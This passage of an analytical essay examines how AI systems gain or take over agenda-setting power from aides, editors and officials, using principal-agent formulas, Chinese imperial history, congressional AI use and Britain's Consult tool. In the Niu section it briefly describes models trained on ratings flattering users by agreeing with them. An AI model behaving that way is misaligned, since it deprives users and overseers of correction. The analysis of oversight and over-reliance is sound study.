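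The formula can be applied twice to cover an aide who starts from AI output. Suppose the minister is informed half the time, as in the first row, but the aide now masters only 20 percent of the files instead of 60. For the rest, he passes on whatever the AI supplies, and it supplies something 90 percent of the time. The aide's own real authority falls from 0.30 to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the AI's is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Of this 0.36, 0.20 is transferred from the aide and 0.16 is added. The minister may not notice the change, because the same aide hands her the same kind of page.

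#### When real authority changes the decision

Real authority matters only where the agent's aims or errors differ from the principal's. In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that the principal and the agent want the same one. The probability that the agent gets a project the principal would not have chosen is (1 − *E*)*e*(1 − α). With α at 0.9, this happens in 3 decisions out of 100 for the staffer in the first row and in about 7 for the AI in the second. But if the AI's recommendations fit the principal's aims better, with α at 0.96, its figure is just under 3, even though it has more than twice the staffer's real authority.

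(An AI system may have no aims in the ordinary sense. For such a system, 1 − α can stand for how often its recommendation differs from the principal's informed choice, whether because of its training, its instructions or a mistake. This stretches the model a little, because Aghion and Tirole's agent never makes mistakes about what he has investigated.)

Added power can even be good for the principal. If her favourite project is worth 1 to her, she can expect 0.5 + 0.30α with the staffer and 0.2 + 0.72α with the AI. The AI is the better choice once α exceeds about 0.71, even without counting the hours of reading it saves her. So showing that an AI system has added power isn't enough to decide whether the office should stop using it.

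#### Why the principal might read less

The fall in *E* in the second row follows from the model. An informed principal gets her favourite project, worth *B*, while one who relies on the agent can expect α*eB*. Knowing the file herself is therefore worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her, and she reads until the added benefit no longer justifies the effort. As the agent becomes better informed or more trustworthy, she gains less from reading and so reads less.

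Suppose, for example, that the burden of each further bit of reading rises in proportion to how much the principal has already done, and that α is 0.9. A principal who chose an *E* of 0.5 with the staffer would then choose about 0.21 with an AI whose *e* is 0.9, which is close to the table's figure. If α were 0.5, she would trust the AI less and cut her reading only to 0.39. Both choices are a sensible use of her time, so warning her against laziness would be misplaced.

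Aghion and Tirole identify other conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including urgent decisions and a principal with too many subordinates to oversee. An AI system could create similar overload by letting an office prepare twice as many briefings a week, which would leave the minister half as much time to check each one.

The 0.12 in the third row assumes that the staffer works as hard as before, but in the model an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate. Under the same assumption about costs, the staffer would cut his *e* from 0.6 to 0.24, and his real authority would fall below 0.05. The chance that at least one of them understands the file would be 85 percent, up from 80 percent with no AI but below the 92 percent that the table's figures imply.

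#### When the principal's information comes from the AI

Multiplying (1 − *E*) by *e* is correct only if the principal's chance of being informed doesn't depend on whether the agent is informed. In the first row, if the principal tends to master the same easy files as the staffer, the staffer's real authority could be as low as 0.10. If the principal mostly masters the files the staffer doesn't, it could be as high as 0.50.

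AI makes this assumption harder to defend. In the third row, the tool raises *E* from 0.5 to 0.8. The extra 0.3 counts as the principal's own knowledge only if the tool leads her to passages that she reads and judges herself. If she accepts the tool's verdict instead, the tool has real authority of 0.30 and the staffer still has 0.12. Together they have 0.42, which is more than the staffer had before the tool was introduced.

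Experiments on assisted checking give reasons for both hope and worry. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people reviewing default judgments, which courts usually grant when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from the errors they missed. This supports the optimistic reading of the third row.

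*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) is less reassuring. On 122 items about which the AI model had low confidence, one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily have been due to chance. People who saw the model's outputs directly also adopted its wrong answers more often than not, so although they looked better informed, part of their information was the model's opinion.

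The way a tool presents its findings seems to affect how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged whether sentences were factually correct. Seeing the assistant's full output led them to rely on it too much, while seeing two outputs with contrasting judgements seemed to reduce this. Raters who saw only evidence or search results did no worse than unassisted raters on the items the model got wrong. A minister who wants a real check should therefore probably ask the tool for the relevant pages before asking for its conclusion.

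There is less evidence that principals read less as they come to trust a tool. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the idea on AI reviewers checking drafts by another AI model. When the reviewers were told that 3 percent of drafts contained errors, although 30 percent did, they made about seven fewer look-ups per draft. Nine look-ups were enough to check every line. Reviewers corrected a wrong figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed it, so their misses came from not looking. But these reviewers were programs responding to costs stated in a prompt, and almost every review checked either everything or nothing, so an experienced minister may behave quite differently.

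### The argument that nothing is new

Someone who thinks the worry about AI exaggerated can argue as follows:

1. Principals already depended on intermediaries to select what they saw.
2. AI systems do the same tasks that those intermediaries did.
3. The power lies in the task, so whoever does the task holds it.
4. Therefore the agenda power of AI systems is transferred from people who already had it.

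The first premise is largely right about ministers, legislators and chief executives, who could never read everything themselves. Citizens also relied on gatekeepers before chatbots. Editors chose their news, search engines ranked their results, and a tenant with a difficult landlord might have asked a knowledgeable cousin. The baseline for citizens is therefore rarely zero, although critics object that most people have no staff and so a chatbot fills an empty position.

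A tenant usually depends less on a chatbot than a minister does on an aide. Suppose the tenant is informed with probability 0.3, and a search engine would have led to an answer with probability 0.4. The search engine then had real authority of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A chatbot that supplies an answer with probability 0.9 has 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, of which 0.35 is added. The 0.28 probably overstates the search engine's authority, because some of it belonged to the authors of the linked pages, who have different interests and among whom the tenant decides whom to believe.

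The second premise is less secure. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) lists four things that managers want from AI: sorting incoming cases, proposing more options, condensing long material, and answering follow-up questions about trade-offs. Briefing writers have always sorted and condensed, but few could produce ten more options on request or answer dozens of questions late at night. These extra services can weaken agenda power. For example, a minister who suspects that her aide has left out an option can ask an AI system for others, which reduces the aide's proposal power even if the system's own list is incomplete.

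The third premise fails as it stands. In the table, agents doing the same task have real authority of 0.30 and 0.72, because they differ in how much they know and in how much their principals read. The task gives an agent the opportunity for power, but the amount of power depends on the information gap between agent and principal. A defender could correctly make the weaker claim that replacing an aide with an AI system transfers power as long as *E* and *e* don't change, but the dispute is about whether they do.

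### The argument that some of the power is new

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. An agent's real authority grows as the agent learns more and as the principal reads less.
2. AI systems know more than the intermediaries they replace, and principals who use them read less.
3. AI systems also advise on choices that previously had no gatekeeper.
4. Therefore some of the agenda power of AI systems is added.

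The first premise follows from the formula if the two sides' information is independent. The conclusion requires only one of the other two premises, so a critic has to reject both.

The second claim is empirical and won't hold everywhere. An AI system may draw on far more law than a junior aide but have no record of what the minister privately promised a colleague. Its *e* could therefore be higher than the aide's on a tax question and lower on a question of party politics. The court-judgment experiment suggests that AI can also raise a principal's *E*. Both effects could easily occur in the same office if the minister checks important files more thoroughly and routine ones hardly at all.

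The reply about editors and search engines weakens the third premise but does not refute it. An editor chose stories for a whole town but could not tell a particular tenant which clause of a lease to worry about. Many people would have decided personal questions like this without an adviser. They may well decide better with a chatbot, but it still has agenda power over them that nobody had before.

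*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and treats AI systems as a new kind of actor. It argues that they structure the choices available to people and institutions, and so effectively make decisions even when humans formally keep the final say. But Kissinger's officials did the same when they offered the president one real option between two absurd ones. So even if AI systems are a new kind of actor, that doesn't show that they add any power. The paper's point about scale is a better argument for added power, since one system can structure more choices than any official could and may tilt them all the same way.

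An AI's agenda power is more plausibly transferred when a well-staffed principal replaces an adviser with the AI and keeps the old checks, and more plausibly added when someone stops reading or never had an adviser.

### Niu's comparison with imperial China

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) makes the fullest historical comparison. Chinese emperors had the final say in principle but couldn't observe a large territory or process all of its paperwork, so they depended on officials who did. Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information needed for decisions. In the "chancellor trap", *potestas* gradually moves to these officials while the emperor keeps *auctoritas*. Three episodes illustrate three ways this can happen.

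The first concerns verification. Late in the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials. Some said it was a horse, some said it was a deer, and some kept quiet. Zhao Gao learned from their answers who would contradict him, and he later had those who said "deer" prosecuted. Everyone else learned that contradicting him was dangerous, so the emperor could no longer check what his chancellor told him by asking anyone else.

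The second is about routing, meaning control over which documents reach the ruler and when. After the An Lushan Rebellion of the eighth century, Tang emperors turned to the eunuchs of the inner court to send military orders faster than the civil service could. The eunuchs gradually gained authority to bring some reports forward and delay others. By delaying a report of famine until the emperor had approved a military campaign, they could keep the famine from affecting his decision without forging anything.

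Niu's third episode is about drafting. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister to concentrate power in his own hands, but one person could not handle all the paperwork. His dynasty came to rely on a Grand Secretariat, whose members wrote a proposed reply on a slip attached to each document. The emperor could approve the slip in red ink or write his own answer. According to the official history of the Ming, he approved what the secretaries proposed and dismissed what they rejected.

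Niu matches each episode with a part of current AI systems:

| Form of control | Imperial case | Counterpart in AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Zhao Gao punishes officials who contradict him | Training on human ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with its user |
| Routing | Eunuchs decide which reports arrive first | Search software that ranks documents and passes only the top few to the model |
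| Drafting | Secretaries attach a proposed reply | A fluent draft that is easier to approve than to redo |

The comparison partly supports each side of the dispute. The Ming emperor removed his most powerful intermediary and acquired another, as we should expect if power comes with the task. But Niu stresses that the three forms of control were largely separate in the historical cases and that AI tools combine them. In many offices one person searches for documents and another writes the briefing, so the writer may notice that the search missed something, and that chance is lost when one system does both.

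The historical parallel for verification is the loosest of the three. Zhao Gao made officials endorse a statement that was visibly false to them and the emperor. A model that flatters its user does nearly the opposite by repeating what the user already believes. The user loses a source of correction, as the emperor did, but nobody has imposed a rival agenda. The parallel for drafting is closer, although the Ming history's description doesn't prove that the secretaries ruled. Secretaries who proposed only what the emperor wanted would have had the same approval rate, by Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions.

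Niu also cites modern cases. Dutch tax authorities used a risk-scoring program that helped label innocent parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, and Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients. Neither relied on a language model. In both cases, officials kept the formal right to review a file but seldom overturned the result. But Niu picked these cases because they failed, so they can't show how often digital administration goes wrong.

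#### The cross-national panel

The paper's statistical analysis tests whether governments with more digital administration have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, using data from ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, which collects failures from press reports and other public sources, has any entry for a country in a given year. The main explanatory variable is the previous year's United Nations Online Service Index, which scores the extent and sophistication of a government's online services from 0 to 1. The model compares each country with itself over time to control for permanent differences between countries.

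The coefficient on the index was −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498, so a rise of 0.1 in the index is associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident. This result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A second method gave a result that was significant at that level, but it could use only six countries because the other four had incidents in every year or in none.

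Online services had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per million people (coefficient −0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu takes this as a sign that digital administration affects whether failures become public at all, but not how many do. This contrast is hard to interpret because the paper presents the regression as covering cases where an incident had been recorded, yet it has the same 80 observations as the first one, so it apparently includes years with no incidents.

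Niu acknowledges that the database contains only failures that became public, so the analysis can't rule out that governments with better digital services are simply safer. An administration that hides its problems has the same clean record as one that solves them. Because the data cover so few countries, Niu calls the statistics suggestive and describes the study as a plausibility probe, not an estimate of cause and effect.

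The panel also provides almost no evidence about whether AI advisers have more agenda power than human ones. It concerns how digital government relates to public scandal, but a tax office that moves its forms online hasn't given a language model anything to select or draft. Most of the period the panel covers also came before such models were common in offices.

Niu suggests that AI systems used for important decisions should keep a record of what they left out. The record would list the documents that reached the model, those the search found but ranked too low to include, and passages cut for length, with a reason for each exclusion. Software could save automatically what Mr. Gates kept by hand for White, and an office could then give the minister the missing documents and see whether she decides differently. The record would not explain why a model dropped a point from a document it received,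 but a reader could find the omission by comparing the document with the model's output.

### Who holds the transferred power

Suppose an AI system takes over an aide's real authority of 0.30. Some of that power may then have no holder, not even the system, in the sense that nobody chose the bias in its outputs or knows about it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) notes that AI systems lack intentions, but their outputs can still diverge from a principal's goals because of biased training data or badly specified objectives. Debnam wanted to separate this general bias from covert control by somebody.

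A practical way to divide the rest is to ask who could change the selection. An aide who can get different options by rewording the request holds some of the power. The ministry, as deployer, also holds some if it can change the options by editing its system prompt or adding documents to the collection. The developer holds power over whatever neither of them can change, even if it never thought about it.

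Park describes the same three levels as "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside supplier has set. To test how far a user could push against those limits, he wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination in a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep producing or halt to find the source. He put each dilemma to four models 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times with each of three added pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis, or competition from rivals.

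With neutral wording, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, two smaller commercial models from 2025, chose the cautious option every time. When Park added a pressure, the commercial option became the majority choice in 25 percent of cases for GPT-5 mini and in one case out of 60 (1.7 percent) for Claude Haiku 4.5. On questions about the welfare of outsiders, the figures were 78 percent for GPT-5 mini and 11 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A firm's choice of supplier therefore also affects how easily its managers can sway the advice.

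To test whether training causes the rigidity, Park compared two versions of Llama 3.1, an older and much smaller model that Meta released in 2024. The first had only learned to predict text, while the second had also gone through the later stage of training. The first leaned towards the cautious option in 10 of the 20 dilemmas, and the second in 19. When a version initially leaned towards caution, pressure reversed its choice in 67 percent of cases for the first and 9 percent for the second.

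The later training also changed whose interests the model put first. In eight further dilemmas, the untuned version ranked shareholders above employees, customers, communities and sustainability in 69 percent of its answers. After the training, that figure fell to 28 percent, while the share of answers ranking customers first rose from 8 to 42 percent. The firm using the model had no part in choosing the new ranking, though many people will prefer it.

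Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but his experiment does not support so strong a claim. His prompts were deliberately simple and described the pressure only briefly. None instructed the model to put the commercial option first, as a deployer's system prompt might. A model asked to list three options might also include one that it would never recommend. The dilemmas concerned matters such as safety and honesty, on which developers train their models with particular care. For a question such as which of ten roads to resurface, the developer's share of the influence is probably much smaller and the deployer's choice of documents more important.

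Some human gatekeepers also relied on a powerful supplier. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, gathers arguments that power is moving from newsrooms to technology companies, because few publishers can afford to build their own AI systems. But the Ohio editors whom Whitney and Becker tested already took much of their mix of news from the wire agencies. Some of the power now passing to developers in newsrooms may therefore come from other suppliers rather than from editors. A minister's office, by contrast, had no comparable single supplier behind its aides. It could also hire an aide with other views or ask the current one to change, whereas an office that rents a model can switch suppliers but usually can't retrain the model.

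The aide who writes the prompt may keep more of the power than anyone else realises. In Park's experiment, two sentences about an imminent financial crisis sometimes reversed the GPT model's recommendation. An aide who knows this can mention the financial crisis in one request and leave it out of the next, then give the minister the answer the aide prefers as the AI system's view. The aide may also escape sanction more easily than if he had signed the advice himself.

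## AI in the work of staffers, briefing writers and consultants

Aides who rely on chatbots rarely leave evidence of it. In June 2026, however, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill and attached a summary whose first line included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* reported in August that one of Luna's staff had pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record. Luna responded that most staff use AI.

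She also said that her staff had used Claude "to correct a draft text", as quoted in Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026). If so, the aide had already picked the facts and Claude had little agenda power. It would have had more if it had written the summary from the amendment itself. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the 2025 defence bill, according to *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025). Few members can have read them all in full, so whoever writes a summary chooses which effects the others hear about. Aides already had that power, and a chatbot that writes the summary mostly takes it over from them.

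### What Congress allows

The House and Senate both let members and staff use Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. House guidance forbids staff to give chatbots sensitive material such as constituents' details, create deepfakes, or use chatbots for personnel decisions or finalising legislation. Breaking the rules can in theory lead to dismissal or even prison, but nobody The Washington Post asked knew of a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone. Most of the staffers it interviewed didn't know the rules. Wilson reports in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that staff at every training session she has given on Capitol Hill were unsure what they were allowed to do.

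The ban on finalising legislation protects formal authority better than real authority, because an aide who makes the last change to a draft apparently complies even if a chatbot chose every option in it.

The Senate's rules are stricter about agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as opening and editing files. In September 2026, NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* described an internal notice from the sergeant at arms, who oversees the chamber's cybersecurity. Senate staff can use chat versions of Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT, but the sergeant at arms has not approved any agents. The approved tools may not independently access Senate drives, shared folders or email.

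The Senate says the rule is meant to protect data, but the rule also leaves some agenda power with staff. An aide decides which documents to give the chatbot, so the aide still controls what Niu calls routing, even where the chatbot does the drafting. An agent with access to the office's files could do both the routing and the drafting. Some offices are apparently not waiting for permission. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told an interviewer that his office uses an AI staffer called Albert for research. His office did not respond when NPR asked how Albert works and whether it complies with the rules.

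### Replacing an aide, or going around one

Representative Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota already uses one system for both routing and drafting. Her office used ChatGPT to build a searchable database of legislation and constituents' material, and AI writes briefing memos from it. Quartz, a business news site, quotes her as saying that this saves "dozens and dozens of hours every week" of staff time, which is at least one full-time job. If aides used to spend those hours reading and condensing, their power over the memos has largely passed to the system. But if the memos also draw on letters that nobody had time to read, the system has power over material that previously had no influence, and the people who wrote those letters are probably better off.

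How much of this power counts as new depends on the comparison year. Committee staffs are about 40 percent smaller than in 1980, as Noveck (2025) told a House committee, and Congress's research and budget agencies have shrunk by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. An AI system that analyses a bill for an understaffed committee may therefore have power that a staffer had in 1980 but no staffer had in 2024.

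Chatbots also help choose who testifies. An aide told The Washington Post that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the members' questions. Suggesting witnesses is proposal power, because a hearing has room for only a few and members mostly hear the facts those witnesses bring. Staff would otherwise have thought of people they knew or taken names from lobbyists, so the chatbot may have replaced a lobbyist's suggestions as much as an aide's. Staff could still reject any suggested name, but they were less likely to notice who had been left out.

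In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with an AI tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The tool sifts documents and generates text meant to comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule. The rule restricts certain budget bills, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority, to provisions that affect the budget. The conservatives chose the aim, and lawyers could have done the same screening, so most of the tool's power is transferred. Democrats have every reason to challenge in the Senate a provision that the tool wrongly clears, but one that it wrongly rules out may disappear before anyone outside the group has seen it.

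Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama bypasses his staff by asking ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives and listening to its spoken answers. He told The Washington Post that you can't know whether the answers are completely correct, "but they put you on the right path", which is close to a definition of agenda power. The chatbot has taken over some of an aide's power if he would otherwise have phoned one, but its power is additional if he would have listened to the radio. In either case, his aides didn't hear the answers and can't easily correct them, but he may return to the office with questions they would have preferred not to raise.

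For legislators without aides, AI's power is best compared with that of their other sources of information. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, uses AI for policy research, constituents' email, speeches and writing legislation. Legislators like her have long taken text from lobbying groups, as the spread of model bills shows. Some of the chatbot's power may therefore replace that of lobbying groups, and the rest is probably new.

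AI can also weaken lobbyists directly. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives, told The Economist (2026) that she checks lobbyists' claims with AI during committee hearings and has caught some of them lying. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she is a better-informed principal, and the lobbyists' real authority falls. But the chatbot has to be right, and invented facts are a serious problem with general-purpose models. Another user in the same article sometimes runs a prompt ten or a hundred times to find the right answer. Repeating the prompt helps against random errors but not against a mistake the model makes every time.

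### What House spending records show

House offices publish their spending, and two organisations have used the records to estimate which AI tools the offices buy. POPVOX, which promotes open data in Congress, found that offices spent $156,693 on AI tools in the five quarters from January 2025 to March 2026, about 72 percent of it on ChatGPT. An analysis by the broadcaster CNBC, reported by Quartz, counted $113,740 in the twelve months to March 2026, 88 percent of it on ChatGPT.

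The shares differ mainly because CNBC and POPVOX counted different products. CNBC's figures for ChatGPT ($100,580) and Claude ($13,160) add up to its total. POPVOX also included $19,883 for Otter.ai, which transcribes speech, $9,179 for the audio and video editor Descript, and small sums for other tools. Without these, ChatGPT's share in its data would be 89 percent. The extra quarter probably explains most of the remaining gap in dollars. CNBC's narrower count is more useful here because a transcription tool that writes down everything selects very little.

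Neither count measures use well, because both leave out free accounts and most or all Senate spending. They also miss the 6,000 Copilot licences that the House bought centrally in 2025, since no entry in the records names Copilot. About half of those licences are in use, according to The Washington Post. If a ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month, CNBC's $100,580 would pay for about 420 subscriptions for a year, compared with roughly 3,000 active Copilot licences. ChatGPT could therefore account for nine-tenths of the spending visible in the records and still have fewer licensed users than Copilot.

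Which AI product an aide uses matters for agenda power because the products have different limits. Copilot refuses requests to criticise parties or politicians, a restriction that no aide chose. An aide who needs attack lines can open another chatbot, so the restriction probably has little effect on what the member says.

### The British government's consultation tool

UK government departments run around 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials or private contractors used to read the responses, sort them into themes and count how often each theme came up. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, uses language models for much of this work. It generates a list of themes from all the responses to a question, and officials edit and approve the list. It then labels each response with one or more themes, and officials can correct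 the labels. Deciding which themes go on the list is a considerable agenda power, because a complaint with no theme of its own can't appear in the count.

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a live Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers from the Scottish Government saw Consult's theme labels for each response and changed any they thought wrong. They left the labels unchanged for 60 percent of responses. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, was 0.76. For example, if Consult chooses themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 0.8.

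Makinson and colleagues argue that policy depends more on how themes rank than on exact counts, and that the rankings were nearly identical. That is mostly fair, but the top two themes changed places on the question they use as an illustration. Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, while the reviewers counted A 250 times and B 329 times. A briefing that began with the public's most common concern would have named A based on Consult's counts and B based on the reviewers'.

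Missing themes were a bigger problem. The reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, often for points that had no theme on the list, while Consult used it only 47 times. The reviewers later found that Consult's original, longer list had covered most of these points. They were lost partly when the tool condensed the list and partly when the officials edited it. The reviewers advised other departments to trust the tool's themes more and change them less. That makes sense if the tool's list is better, but it would also move authority from the officials to the tool. The officials' edits did add something, because they knew what the decision would require and so split a theme covering all protected characteristics into one for each.

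The largest test came later in 2025, on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses and that Consult's labels matched the reviewers' labels more closely than two reviewers' labels matched each other. The scores for the water consultation in this table come from the UK Government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

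| Consultation | F1 score, Consult against a reviewer | F1 score, two reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits, main responses | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, two reviewers each | 0.42 and 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, one reviewer each | 0.86 | None |

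The comparison for the main disability responses is less fair than it looks. The score for two reviewers comes from the first phase of testing, while Consult's comes from the second, after experts had given more feedback on the themes. Clearer themes would have raised the reviewers' score too. On the campaign responses, which people sent through an outside website, Consult's score almost doubled between the first phase and the second. In the first phase, it scored slightly lower than the two reviewers on these responses, though the difference could be due to chance.

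The reviewers also started from Consult's labels and typically spent 19 seconds on a response. They probably let some doubtful labels stand, which would raise Consult's score and the reviewers' agreement with each other. The science department's official record of the tool, DSIT's *Consult*, describes an earlier test that compared the tool's answers and those of two policy advisers with a supervisor's. The tool matched the supervisor on 62 percent of themes, while the advisers did so on 70 to 73 percent. But that version ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

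In the disability consultation, reviewers found a point that no theme covered in only 4.5 percent of responses. The rate was almost the same for people who reported a disability (4.41 percent) and those who didn't (4.39 percent), so the list of themes doesn't seem to have missed one group's points more than the other's.

#### What reaches the decision-maker

Policymakers get a dashboard that shows how often each theme came up and lets them open the original responses. Officials then write a report. Neither evaluation covers what reached ministers, but the Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, published the results of its analysis. It received 50,114 responses, most of them through campaigns, and for open questions it lists the top themes with percentages. One question asked which outcome people wanted most from the water system. Nationalisation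 was not among the options offered, but the published analysis shows that 19 percent of the 361 people who explained an answer of "other" mentioned it.

Water companies, regulators and environmental groups often sent long submissions in their own format, which the Commission's policy experts read individually. The Commission could therefore consider a regulator's argument itself, but it usually saw an ordinary citizen's answer only as part of a percentage. Officials sorting by hand also reduced citizens' answers to themes and counts, so most of Consult's agenda power previously belonged to them. Consult would gain some further power if officials began to accept lists of themes that they would once have argued over.

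Some of those people worked for private consultants. According to DSIT, departments very commonly outsourced this analysis, and one aim of giving them Consult for free is to save the cost of outsourcing. Power over the themes then passes from a contractor to the department's officials, the government team that built the tool and the developer of the underlying model.

Campaign consultants are more like congressional aides who start from AI output. A firm that asks a chatbot to suggest themes for a 2026 midterm campaign still decides which suggestions reach the candidate. Its clients may end up with similar campaigns, but Nyhan and Montgomery found that this already happened when consultants did the thinking themselves. A chatbot used this way would mostly gain power that the firm already had. More of its power would be new if a candidate for county office who could never afford a consultant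 asked it directly.

### Rejecting the machine's summaries

The Congressional Research Service, which writes official summaries of bills for Congress, used a stricter test than the British government did. It has a backlog of thousands of bills and tried AI on 3,000 summaries, according to Legis1. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that fewer than 3 percent met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). This figure doesn't show how serious the failures were, since a summary might fail for one wrong citation or for misstating the whole bill. A fair comparison with human analysts would also need the pass rate for their first drafts.

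Wilson argued in March that no AI system can be completely accurate, and that requiring it would leave expensive tools unused. The Service has good reason to be strict, because members of both parties rely on its summaries. But by being strict it keeps its agenda power only over the bills it manages to summarise. If a bill has no official summary, an aide may ask a chatbot for one, and nobody at the Service will check it.

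### More drafts for the same reviewers

So far AI has mostly taken over work from human gatekeepers, but it also makes work for them. Lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into the exact wording of a bill. In August 2026, Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* reported that the office was struggling with AI-generated drafts, based on interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked with it. One adviser said that repairing such a draft takes the lawyers longer than writing the bill themselves, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

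Some of the mistakes look technical but change who benefits. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI has trouble telling whether money should be given as a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A deduction is usually worth more to people who pay a higher rate of tax, so the choice is political even if nobody in the member's office noticed making it. Similarly, a bill that defines "state" as only the fifty states can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme.

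The workload figures are weaker evidence than the interviews. Requests to the office rose 72 percent in the first 60 days of the current Congress compared with the same period two years earlier (from 3,271 to 5,623), a figure Politico cited, but only 5.7 percent over the first 13 months (from 21,979 to 23,239). Excluding the first 60 days, requests fell by about 6 percent. Members seem to have sent their requests earlier rather than sending many more. The longer trend also began before chatbots. The number of bills introduced in the House rose from 6,536 in the 2015–16 Congress to 10,564 in the 2023–24 Congress, and nearly four-fifths of that growth came before 2023. If AI has increased the office's burden, it has probably done so mainly by making each draft slower to check. In testimony from March 2026 quoted by The Next Web, Burke, who heads the office, wrote that it was preparing for AI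 to expand its workload. He added that text from outside, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes much longer to review.

Overload can increase or reduce a reviewer's power. Suppose an office can properly review 100 drafts a month. If 120 arrive, someone must decide which 20 will wait, and if 200 arrive, half must wait. The order in which the office takes drafts then affects more bills, and any bill still waiting when the Congress ends dies. This gives the office blocking power, even though its lawyers may not want to block anything. Some of that power belongs to whoever can demand priority. Burke gives the example of a team busy with a committee's bill while individual members' requests pile up, which favours committee chairs over ordinary members.

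If the office instead tries to review all 200 drafts, each gets half as much attention. The lawyers will miss more, so whatever the chatbot or the aide wrote is more likely to survive. The lawyers have less authority over the wording in practice, even though they still review every bill.

Something similar may be happening to aides who sort incoming material. Marci Harris, who trains congressional staff to use AI, told CNBC that lobbyists and constituents now use it to send longer and more detailed submissions. As more material arrives, more depends on what aides choose to pass on, and aides were already poor judges of what their constituents wanted. But an aide with too much to read will be tempted to have a chatbot condense it, which shifts much of the extra power to the chatbot.

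Since 2025, legislative counsel have also let offices that bring their own text request formatting only, with no legal check. This leaves the lawyers more time for members who want their advice, but drafting errors can go uncorrected. If a member's chatbot defined "state" as the fifty states, for example, the formatted bill can still exclude Washington DC from the programme.

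## AI chatbots and news editors as selectors of the news

Researchers have compared AI selection with older kinds of selection most directly in news. Anyone can put a question to a chatbot and a search engine and compare the results with that day's news sites, whereas outsiders rarely see what an aide left out of a memo.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, found that 10 percent of people get news from a chatbot in a given week, up from 7 percent in 2025. The survey covered about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories. In the youngest age group, 17 percent use chatbots for news, compared with 5 percent in the oldest. Use grew most among people aged 25 to 34, by 4 percentage points. The trade publication Press Gazette reports that 16 percent of people under 35 use chatbots for news, compared with 7 percent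 of those 35 and over. Only 1 percent of respondents call AI their main source of news.

According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), use doubled to 12 percent in Greece and 14 percent in South Korea but did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Britain had the lowest figure of all, 4 percent.

These numbers leave out the AI summaries that search engines show above their links. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* describes a London School of Economics study in which 20.3 percent of Britons used chatbots to look for political information and 24.6 percent got it from Google's summaries. The gap between 4 and 20 percent probably exists because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who asks a chatbot what a party would do about rents may not think of that as getting the news, and may not do it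 every week.

### From the question to the answer

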